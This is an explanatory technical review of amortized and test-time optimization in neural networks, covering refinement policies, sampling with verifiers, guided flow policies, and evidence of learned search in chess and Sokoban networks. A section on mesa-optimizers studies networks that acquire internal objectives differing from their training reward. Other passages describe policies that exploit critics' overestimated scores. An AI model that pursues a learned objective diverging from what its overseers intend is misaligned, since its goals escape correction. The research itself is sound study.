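Marino and colleagues built a semi-amortized policy for simulated robots. An ordinary policy network turns the state x into λ, the means and spreads of a bell curve over actions. Theirs repeatedly applies the rule

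λ ← f(x, λ, ∇J)

where J is the critic's average score for the actions that λ describes, plus the bonus for randomness, and ∇J is the slope of J at the current λ. In each state, the network starts from a standard bell curve and applies the rule five times. Each time it outputs a proposal δ and a gate ω between 0 and 1, and the new λ is ωλ + (1 − ω)δ. With a current mean of 0.1, a proposal of 0.6 and a gate of 0.8, the mean moves to 0.2. Training teaches the network how far to move, so it needs few steps. Adam needed more than ten times as many to reach a comparable score.

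Marino and colleagues estimated the amortization gap starting from the network's output, because a critic is usually most accurate near the actions the policy already takes. The average gap was smaller for the five-step policy than for a one-pass policy on every robot, and five more steps shrank it further.

Closing the gap made almost no difference to how well the trained robots moved. The gaps were small compared with J, and 50 extra gradient steps on the one-pass policy's outputs did not noticeably change the return. Five extra applications of the rule did not generally help the five-step policy either, and the return fell slightly on two robots.

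Refinement had a larger effect when it ran throughout training. With this training, the five-step policy matched or beat the one-pass policy on every task. On a simulated cheetah, policies trained with more applications of the rule generally earned higher returns. Refining during training probably helps more because the robot tries out the refined actions, and the resulting rewards correct the critic where it was wrong. This correction doesn't happen when refinement begins after training.

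Part of the benefit also came from exploration, because different random starts can lead the refinement to different peaks of J. A one-pass policy that could output several clusters of actions matched refinement on two robots but not on the cheetah, so exploration does not explain the whole benefit.

A policy that uses its objective during inference can also adapt when the objective changes. Marino and colleagues replaced the cheetah's critic with a score that used a learned model of the robot's movements. The trained refiner immediately performed as well as an agent trained on the new score. A one-pass policy would need retraining to use a new score.

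### Drawing many answers

Sampling needs no slope, only a way to recognize a good answer. If each answer is right with probability p, and a perfect checker finds a right answer whenever there is one, then N independent tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, at least one of 16 tries succeeds 56% of the time, and 59 tries are enough for 95%. If p = 0.001, the chance of success in 16 tries is 1.6%, and reaching 95% takes 2,995 tries. If p is zero, no number of tries helps.

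The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate over many problems can give the wrong result. Suppose a network solves half of a set of problems on its first try. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every try, 16 tries will solve practically all of them. If it always solves one half and never solves the other, extra tries add nothing.

Extra tries help most when the success rate is in the middle of the range. Four tries raise a success rate of 1% by about 3 points, a rate of 40% by 47 points, and a rate of 95% by 5 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern for language models. Extra samples from a weak model mostly fail too, and a strong model already solves most of the questions without them.

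Real checkers also make mistakes. If p = 0.05 and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 10,000 answers it accepts 500 right ones and 475 wrong ones. A random choice among the accepted answers is right only 51% of the time, however many answers the network draws.

### Steering a robot's action while it forms

Sampling takes a lot of computation when a policy generates each action in many steps, as flow policies do. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic while the action is still being generated. At each step, a flow policy moves the action along a velocity that it learned by imitation. Adding the critic's gradient to this velocity should steer the action towards higher scores. But the critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradient at a half-finished one can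 point the wrong way.

Their method, Q-Guided Flow, first estimates where the flow would end if it continued in a straight line:

â = a + (1 − t)v

Here a is the partly generated action, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For the next small step, the method adds the critic's slope at â, multiplied by a weight, to v. Suppose a = 0.2, t = 0.5 and v = 0.6, so that â = 0.5. If the critic's score is −(y − 0.8)², its slope at â is 0.6. With a weight of 1 and a step of 0.1, the action moves to 0.32, compared with 0.26 without guidance.

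On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, the guided policy did better than earlier gradient-based ways of using a critic at inference, and slightly better than the best of five methods that train the policy on the critic. Every method used the same critic, so the differences come from how each one used it. Guidance did better than drawing four actions and keeping the best, and it used far less computation. Sixteen draws did slightly better than guidance alone, and four guided draws matched sixteen unguided ones.

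The critic mattered more than the policy. When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on less of the data, down to a quarter, performance fell on some tasks. When they cut the policy's data in the same way, performance stayed about the same because guidance made up for the loss.

### Verifiers and written skills for language models

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of extra computation in language models: lengthening one chain of reasoning, sampling complete answers and choosing among them, and branching from partial answers. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) compares sampling with reinforcement learning on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics. The base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 57.7% in one try, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 74.7%. Hong, Yu and Pan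 also trained a smaller model, the verifier, to score the unchanged base model's reasoning. When the base model wrote 16 solutions and the verifier chose one, accuracy was 74.6%.

The model trained by reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as the other system with much less computation per question, because it writes one solution while the other system writes 16 and scores them all.

At least one of the 16 solutions was right for 88.6% of the problems, so the verifier lost 14 points by choosing wrong solutions when right ones were available. All 16 were wrong on the other 11.4% because some problems are much harder for the base model than others. If the model had had a 57.7% chance of solving each problem, all 16 tries would have failed on only about one problem in a million.

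Hong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made unusual correct solutions rarer. Over 300 training steps, the most likely correct solutions became about 1.6 times as likely, while the least likely fell to about a third of their original probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so a correct solution that never appears in the training samples loses probability to the ones that do. On the problems that the reinforcement-learning model failed in all 16 tries, using the verifier to choose among the base model's solutions gave a correct one 6.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for choosing at random. These problems were selected because the reinforcement-learning model failed them, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better on hard problems in general.

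Reasoning can also be amortized without changing a model's parameters. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent records of a model's attempts at 35 to 50 training tasks from one field. The agent looked for recurring mistakes and wrote a "skill", a set of instructions 40 to 130 lines long. Singh and colleagues then added the skill to the prompt of the same model with its reasoning mode switched off. In one household task, the model had to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the skill, it never cooled the tomato and repeated the command "look" until it ran out of steps. With the skill, which included the instruction that "cool" calls for a separate cooling command, the model finished the task.

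The results for GPT-5.4-mini on new tasks were:

| Tasks | No reasoning | Reasoning | Skill, no reasoning | Output tokens, reasoning | Output tokens, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 56.7% | 71.3% | 78.7% | 3,723 | 832 |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 3,291 | 831 |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 2,143 | 597 |
| Retail support | 32.5% | 35.0% | 40.8% | 1,615 | 565 |

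The telecom skill cost $2.44 to write and saves 1,546 output tokens per conversation. If output tokens cost $5 per million, the skill pays for itself after about 316 conversations, not counting the cost of the recorded attempts. The skills recovered 55% of the benefit of reasoning in telecom support and 68% in spreadsheet work. Work in both fields depends more on details of each case that a fixed text cannot cover in advance, such as which phone line a customer has just changed.

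The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In retail support, the advantage of reasoning amounts to one task in 40. With a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, skills raised three of the four scores but lowered the retail score from 60.0% to 55.8%.

### Extra attempts by models that already reason

The models in Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, reason at length before they answer, so extra attempts come on top of a good deal of computation. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported tests of five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks. A single attempt could already use up to 131,072 tokens on a mathematics or programming problem. They then allowed two or four times as much and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

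| Tasks | Two candidates | Three or four candidates and a judge | Criticize and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Work in phone apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line work | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The same model wrote the candidates and judged them, choosing among three answers in mathematics and programming and among four plans of action in the other tasks. Only two of the models could run the last method. In mathematics, the rule for two candidates is a majority vote, which can't improve on the first answer.

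In programming, whether extra computation helped depended on how the system chose between candidates. With two candidates, keeping the program that passed more of the examples in the problem statement solved 31 tasks that a single attempt had missed and lost none. The judge did much worse, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues reanalyzed the same sets of three programs, keeping the first one whenever the judge failed to choose, the number of correct submissions rose from 376 to 437 out of 500. Choosing by the examples gave 453, and only 457 of the sets contained a correct program.

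Phone-app tasks are harder to retry because a failed attempt changes the state of the apps. The systems therefore wrote several plans, chose one and carried it out. A stage of this procedure failed in 117 of 160 tasks for one model and in 159 for another, so the negative results for these models are little evidence about whether comparing plans helps.

Switching to a stronger model was also sometimes a cheaper way to get better answers than adding computation. On 60 mathematics problems, a setup with three candidates and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers from 46 to 52 and its cost per problem from 5.1 to 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt at 10.3 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half, this setup cost slightly less than Opus but was still less accurate.

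### A better optimum of the wrong score

Refinement closes the gap only as measured by the score it optimizes, so it can make the answer worse if that score is wrong. Marino and colleagues found that their five-step policy increased the critic's overestimation. A critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, so a policy that is better at finding overrated actions also feeds those errors into the critic's training.

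The usual protection against overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower score, which equals their mean minus β times their standard deviation, with β = 1. Marino and colleagues raised β to 2.5 on most robots, which reduced the overestimation. If the critics score an action 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the training value is 6 with β = 1 and 3 with β = 2.5. An action that both critics score 7 keeps a value of 7. If β is too large, the estimates become too pessimistic and training gets worse.

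Zhou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they took the critic's slope at half-finished actions. The resulting actions had higher critic scores than those of any other method, including picking the best of many samples, but the robots did poorly. These actions were also the farthest from the training data, and critics tend to overestimate the value of such actions.

Sampling has the same weakness. Hariri and colleagues note that drawing more candidates can eventually lower the quality of the chosen one, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose 99% of answers are worth between 0 and 10, spread evenly, and the scorer rates them correctly. The remaining 1% are worth nothing, but the scorer gives them 12. The average true value of the top-scoring answer is then:

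| Answers drawn | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 |

The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising towards 12. The same pattern occurred with the robot model in the earlier section, whose success collapsed as it drew more samples.

### Training on the refined answers

Refinement takes extra computation for every answer, but a network can learn to give the refined answers directly. AlphaZero is trained this way, with tree search supplying the refined answers. Suppose a network is right 5% of the time, and a perfect checker chooses among four independent tries. The chosen answer is right 18.5% of the time. If training makes the network reproduce the chosen answers exactly, its first try is right 18.5% of the time, and four tries succeed 56% of the time. After a second round of training, four tries succeed 96% of the time. A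 third round brings the network's first try to 96%, the same success rate as 64 tries from the original network.

Real training reproduces the refined answers imperfectly, so the gains are smaller. The network also learns the checker's mistakes. With the checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, repeated rounds would produce a network that is right 51% of the time and otherwise gives wrong answers that the checker accepts.

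*GoldenStart* uses the latest policy to search again for good starting points at every training step, so the learned starting points can improve along with the policy. In its toy task, the initial data contained no examples from the two best regions, but the learned starting points moved towards those regions after the policy had explored and trained further.

The chess engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained more often on positions where search had substantially changed the network's probabilities. In an earlier version, errors spread through the self-play loop. That version left the late part of long games out of the main training targets and used only shallow searches there, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate the training data. The network became bad at finishing won games, so more games reached the length limit without a result, and the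 program labelled each of those games in full with the estimate from a shallow search. These labels made the network even worse at finishing games, and at the worst point 36% to 38% of new training positions had them. The changes that fixed the problem included running a full search at the cutoff and returning late positions to training.

The loop can also stop improving before play is perfect. With longer training, the final chess network's strength levelled off whether it used 64 or 400 searches per move. The author expects further training of the same kind to add tens of Elo points at most, but the engine is still about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale.

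## Whether a network can learn to search inside itself

Training could make the distinction between amortized and direct optimization less clear. A network trained only to give good answers might learn to compare options in its own layers, if comparing options is a good way to reach those answers. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

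Whether a given network searches depends on the definition of search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. By this definition, a network that looks ahead along a single line of play has a plan but doesn't search. A stricter definition would also require an explicit objective, meaning a score inside the network that ranks outcomes.

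In one forward pass each layer runs once, so any search has to fit into a fixed number of steps. A system that runs many passes can store intermediate results between them and search for longer on harder problems.

### Looking ahead in one pass

A chess network could choose a strong move from the general appearance of the position, without representing what happens next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero does this, with its tree search switched off. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, because simple rules of thumb are least likely to be enough for those puzzles.

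Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. The researchers could therefore alter what the network had computed about one square and leave the rest alone. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as a missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran both boards through Leela's network and copied one square's activations at one layer from the changed board into the run on the original.

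In each puzzle the player makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up. Copying the activations of the square where the follow-up would land made the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. In one middle layer, the average effect was equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

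The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. Blocking this single connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. On puzzles that had a single best line and that Leela had solved, it identified the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random parameters.

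Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was faint. The mechanisms varied with the type of position, and one attention head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not rule out that the network recognizes sophisticated patterns instead of planning. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that late layers sometimes override a correct move found earlier, so look-ahead does not guarantee the right move.

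### Comparing candidate moves

To look for signs that Leela compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 positions in which it gave each of two roughly equal first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the landing square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the later consequences of both lines affect the choice.

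Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with thousands of simpler units called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each candidate move they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. The lists for the network's top two moves shared only 7% of their features on average, and less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Switching off a feature affected later features on the same move's list far more than those on the other move's list.

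BT4 therefore seems to work out its candidates in parallel and mostly separately. These separate pathways are weak evidence of search, because an image classifier also computes a score for every label and picks the highest, which is not usually considered search.

One of Lin and colleagues' cases does not look like search. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. When they removed a white pawn that played no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A program that checked every legal move would find the mate with or without that pawn.

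They also measured BT4's accuracy on Lichess puzzles, without search:

| Mate in | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 70.7% |

An exhaustive search to a fixed depth finds every mate within that depth. BT4 missed about 80 of the mates in one, so its look-ahead must be selective. It also won all five games against a human rated over 2100, which shows that a network can play well with unreliable look-ahead, though five games against one person are a small test.

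### Training a network to predict the future

Leela learned to look ahead without being trained specifically to do so. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to look ahead explicitly. The system, DiffuSearch, learns from Stockfish's preferred lines to predict the next four moves from a chess position and the positions between them. It starts with blanks and fills them in over 20 rounds, each time keeping the predictions it is most confident about and redoing the others. It then plays the first move of the predicted line.

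Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with a network of the same design that they trained on the same 10,000 games to predict only the next move. DiffuSearch had an Elo rating of 1728 and the one-step network 1075. By the Elo formula, a lead of 653 points corresponds to an expected score of about 98%. With 100,000 training games, the lead was 528 points.

DiffuSearch also beat a version of the one-step network that used tree search with 100 simulations per move. This is a weak test of learned look-ahead against real search, because the tree search relied on a poor evaluation network. With 100,000 training games, adding the search raised the one-step network's rating by only 2 points.

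The researchers varied what the network had to predict and measured how often its next move matched Stockfish's:

| Training target | Match |
|---|---|
| Next move only | 22.1% |
| Next moves, without positions | 15.1% |
| Random later moves, with the correct resulting positions | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's later moves, with the resulting positions | 41.3% |

Most of the gain came from learning how moves change the board. Learning which later moves are good added less than 2 points. Adding layers also helped more than adding rounds, so probably much of the useful interaction between present and future happens within single passes.

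DiffuSearch produces one line of play, without alternatives. Ye and colleagues call this implicit search, but by the definition above they have demonstrated only look-ahead. In the smaller version, only about half of the moves predicted for the fourth step were even legal.

### Plans that grow over several steps

The most detailed evidence of something like search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied networks that apply their three layers three times before each move and carry a memory from one move to the next. These networks learn from reward alone, without a built-in model of what their moves do.

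Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activations for each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predicted pushes formed routes, which grew several at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

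To check that the routes affected behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels where the agent could take a short path or a long one. They added numbers to the activations to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as part of the plan. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% when they added random numbers of similar size. Steering a box onto a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

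Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. The plan their probe read from the network was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster during the circle than at other times. When they made the network wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared and the success rate rose by 4.7%. Training evidently favored this habit, which gives the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

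In 2024 the team could find no internal value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. The following year, several of the same researchers examined the connections inside a network of this type and found a mechanism much closer to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe how it works:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
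2. Learned connections extend each route, one square at a time, in the direction it is already going or around a corner.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last part, so that another route can develop.
4. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they disabled the connections responsible, both stayed active. This mechanism generates partial plans, discards bad ones and selects among the rest, so it meets most of the 2024 definition of search.

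It is harder to say whether the network has an objective. The strength of a route's activations works as a rough score, which targets raise and obstacles lower. But the training reward penalizes every step, while the score doesn't fall as a route gets longer. Short routes usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose internal value differs from the reward in a harmless way. That conclusion is reasonable if a score for routes counts as a goal. But the score is so closely tied to the mechanism that constructs routes that the experiments give no reason to think the network could pursue the same goal by other means.

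Unlike an ordinary search program, the network also has trouble keeping long routes stable in its memory, so extra time does not always help. With a modified output stage, the 2024 network solved long zigzag levels on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, however much extra time it had. Making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled the 2025 network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares.

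### Written reasoning as search

Language models have a much larger memory for intermediate results because they can use the text they write. Each token takes one forward pass, and each pass receives everything the model has written so far as input. If a model is asked for a number between 20 and 30 whose square ends in 76, it might write that 22 squared is 484, reject 22, write that 24 squared is 576, and stop. It has generated candidates, tested them and selected one, which is search by any of the definitions above, even if no single pass compared candidates.

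Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behavior. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself partway through its written reasoning. Such a model is still amortized in one respect, because a trained policy predicts every token, including the ones that abandon an attempt. Training has amortized the procedure for finding answers, and the model carries out that procedure afresh for each problem. It can also write more for a harder problem, so it is not limited in the same way to what a fixed amount of computation can solve.

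There is much less evidence of search within a single pass of a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it was unresolved whether they optimize a goal internally. They also noted that the most detailed account of a large model's computations, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, covers only individual prompts. Chess and Sokoban may be unusually likely to produce search, since both have fixed rules and reward looking several moves ahead. The results for these games show that training can produce look-ahead, and in Sokoban a simple form of search, but they don't show how often this happens in networks trained on text.

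## Smoothness bias and narrow optima

Some solutions work only under exact conditions. A key opens a lock only if its cuts are accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, and a queen sacrifice that wins a chess game may lose it if one pawn is a square further forward. Policies can get stuck at local peaks in a critic, but networks also tend to miss such solutions for three other reasons. Training fits slowly varying functions before sharply varying ones. A policy whose output varies continuously with its input can't jump from one good action to another. Randomness in a policy's actions also averages the value of a narrow peak with that of its surroundings.

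### Slow variation first

Adding up waves can produce almost any curve, with slow waves giving the broad shape and fast waves giving the sharp corners and narrow peaks. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles between 0 and 1 and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first. It did so again when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, even though missing the fastest wave then added 100 times as much squared error as missing the slowest. They called this tendency spectral bias, and it is also known as smoothness bias.

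Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical explanation in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. They proved that very wide networks learn separate components of the target function, each at its own rate. Suppose the error in one component shrinks as exp(−t) with training time t, and the error in a sharper one as exp(−0.01t). When the first error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the second is still above 95%, and it needs 100 times as much training to reach 1%.

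A single narrow spike is especially hard to learn because it contains all frequencies equally. Rahaman and colleagues fitted networks of different depths and widths to one. Adding a few layers at a time helped a lot, while multiplying the width helped much less. When they capped the size of the parameters, the network couldn't learn the high frequencies. A network's steepest possible slope depends on the product of its layers' weights, and training increases those weights only gradually. The network therefore learns steep functions late, and until then it fits the spike with a low, wide bump.

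This order of learning can be useful. Rahaman and colleagues added artificial noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Noise that varied slowly from image to image hurt the network's best performance on new images, but quickly varying noise hardly affected it, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports similar learning curves, in which accuracy on clean test data rose sharply early in training although some training labels were wrong. An amortized optimizer benefits in the same way when its training solutions contain errors. However, the network also smooths away real exceptions, such as the few contexts where the best answer differs from that in similar contexts.

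The bias also appears in large practical networks. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured it in image classifiers. Changes that improved accuracy on small photographs tended to make the learned function vary faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class.

The strength of the bias depends on the network's design and inputs. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), networks whose activation functions have a sharp kink show it less than networks with smoother ones, and high-frequency errors can remain after the training loss has almost stopped falling. Networks don't always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes the bias as a preference for the main patterns of variation in the dataset. In its toy example, inputs built around a particular frequency led the network to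 learn that frequency before the lower ones. Rahaman and colleagues had earlier found something similar with inputs on a flower-shaped curve. The network learned the same high-frequency signal along the curve more easily when the flower had more petals.

A designer can use this effect deliberately. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) starts from the theoretical result that a critic needs exponentially more training steps to learn the high-frequency parts of the value function than the low-frequency ones. It changes the critic's input layer to turn the state and action into a set of waves, which makes sharp variation easier to learn. This one-line code change gave state-of-the-art results on hard control tasks with a fraction of the usual computation.

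### When the best action jumps

Suppose a robot has to drive around a pillar. The context x is the position of its goal, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the action u is where it passes the pillar, on the same scale. Any u between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the pillar. The best action is −1 when the goal is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, so the best action jumps at x = 0.

The output of an ordinary policy network is a continuous function of x. If it is −1 for goals on the far left and +1 for goals on the far right, it must take every value in between somewhere, including the ones that hit the pillar. How often this happens depends on the slope:

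1. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of x.
2. Getting from −0.5 to 0.5 then takes a stretch of x at least 1/L long.
3. If the goals are spread evenly over the range from −1 to 1, which is 2 units long, at least 1/(2L) of all drives end in a collision.

With L = 10, that is 5% of drives, and with L = 100 it is 0.5%. More training can make the slope steeper and the stretch shorter, but a collision within that stretch is just as bad.

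A network trained on the objective can instead pass on the right every time. Say the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for the extra driving when the car passes on the wrong side. Always passing on the right then has an average penalty of 0.5 points per drive, since half of the goals are on the left. Switching sides has an average penalty of at least 100/(2L) = 50/L points, which is less than 0.5 only if the slope L is above 100. If L is below 100, the best policy the network can represent ignores the goal.

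Amos notes that amortization methods usually assume that the best answer varies smoothly with the context almost everywhere. The robot meets this condition, since its best action is constant on each side and jumps at a single point. But a jump in the best action does not always matter. If the score were x × u, the best action would also jump from −1 to +1 at x = 0. With a goal at x = 0.01, though, the middle action u = 0 would lose only 0.01 points. The jump matters for the robot because the actions between the two good ones are bad.

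Choosing among separate options avoids the problem. If a network gives "left" the score −x and "right" the score x, and the robot takes the option with the higher score, both scores change slowly, with slopes of −1 and 1, but the choice switches at x = 0 and the robot never steers into the pillar. Chess networks choose moves this way, and language models choose tokens this way. This method is harder to use for a robot with many joints, because ten settings for each of 17 joints make 10¹⁷ combinations. A flow policy can partly avoid the problem, because its random starting point can determine whether the robot goes left or right, and only the few starting points in between lead to a collision.

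Separate options don't remove the smoothness bias. The scores in the pillar example vary slowly, but in other problems they must change sharply between similar contexts, and the policy will be slow to learn those changes.

### How noise hides a narrow peak

Many policies add random noise to their actions during training in order to explore. Such a policy learns from the average score of the actions around its central choice. Take a critic with a broad hill at a = 0 and a narrow spike at a = 2:

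Q(a) = exp(−a²/2) + 5 exp(−(a − 2)²/(2 × 0.01²))

The hill has height 1 and width 1, and the spike has height 5 and width 0.01. Without noise, the best action is clearly 2. Now suppose the policy picks a central action m and adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over this noise spreads the spike out without changing the area under it. Its width grows to √(0.01² + σ²), so its height shrinks to

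5 × 0.01 / √(0.01² + σ²)

The hill's height becomes 1/√(1 + σ²) by the same rule. At σ = 0.5, the spike is only 0.10 high and the hill is 0.89. A policy centred on the spike also gets something from the edge of the hill, so its average score is a little higher than the spike's height alone:

| Noise σ | Average score, centred on the hill | Average score, centred on the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
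| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.14 |

After blurring, the spike is the higher peak only when σ is below about 0.06, six times the spike's width. At σ = 0.5 it is no longer a separate peak. The hill is so steep near a = 2 that the blurred spike is only a slight bulge on its side, and a policy that started exactly on the spike would move off it towards the hill.

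Reducing the noise later in training doesn't bring the policy back. By then its centre is on the hill, and with σ = 0.05 the spike is 40 standard deviations away. Larger noise reaches further but rarely hits anything so narrow. With the centre at 0 and σ = 0.5, about one action in 187,000 falls within 0.01 of the spike. Noise large enough to reach the spike is too large for the policy to benefit from staying there.

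If the noise can't be removed, for instance because the robot's motors are imprecise, the hill is the better choice. If the noise is only for exploration, the policy loses about 4 points by settling on the hill. In the earlier breakdown, fixed noise is part of the policy's form, so the best policy of the same form would also choose the hill at σ = 0.5, and the measured amortization gap could be zero.

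The calculation assumes that the critic contains the spike. If the critic's training actions were spread evenly between −5 and 5, only about 0.6% of them would fall within 0.03 of the peak, and smoothness bias would flatten the spike in the critic's fit to them. The calculation is the same whether the spike is a real opportunity, an error in the critic or an exploit.

### A winning move as a narrow optimum

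Chess is a cleaner test of smoothness bias because its moves are separate options and a network that always plays its top-ranked move adds no noise. The test is then whether the network's scores can change sharply enough from one position to the next. Giving up a queen is a mistake in nearly all positions but wins in a few, so the value of such a move is low almost everywhere, with narrow peaks.

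Sandmann and colleagues examined which move a 15-layer Leela network would play if its computation stopped early. For each layer, they switched off all later layers and passed the intermediate result to the network's output stage. The moves improved quickly over the first few layers, hardly at all in the middle ones, and fastest in the last few. In a tournament, the version that stopped one layer early was rated 1670 and the full network 2268.

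The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In many of the others, an earlier layer chose the winning move but a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", and 57% of them involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. They also collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that rules of thumb seldom solve. In 68% of these, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. In 97% of cases, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it played.

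One of the network's 15 layers could produce the right move by luck. To check for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The square where the player's follow-up move would land mattered in the same way as in solved puzzles, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also kept only puzzles in which the network, once shown the first correct move, gave each later correct move a probability above 50%.

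To find out why the network abandoned the winning moves, they scored each layer's preferred moves with hand-written measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and late layers increasingly favoured safety. They then shifted the network's activations one layer before the end, in the direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost, and the same shift recovered 71.7% of the larger collection. Random shifts had a much smaller effect. The Stockfish measures only approximate what the network represents, but the experiment shows that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures.

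Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search, a tree search that the network had learned to copy, on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so it did not share the network's preference for safe moves there. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. They most likely never did, and the network carried over a preference that is right in most training positions to positions where it is wrong.

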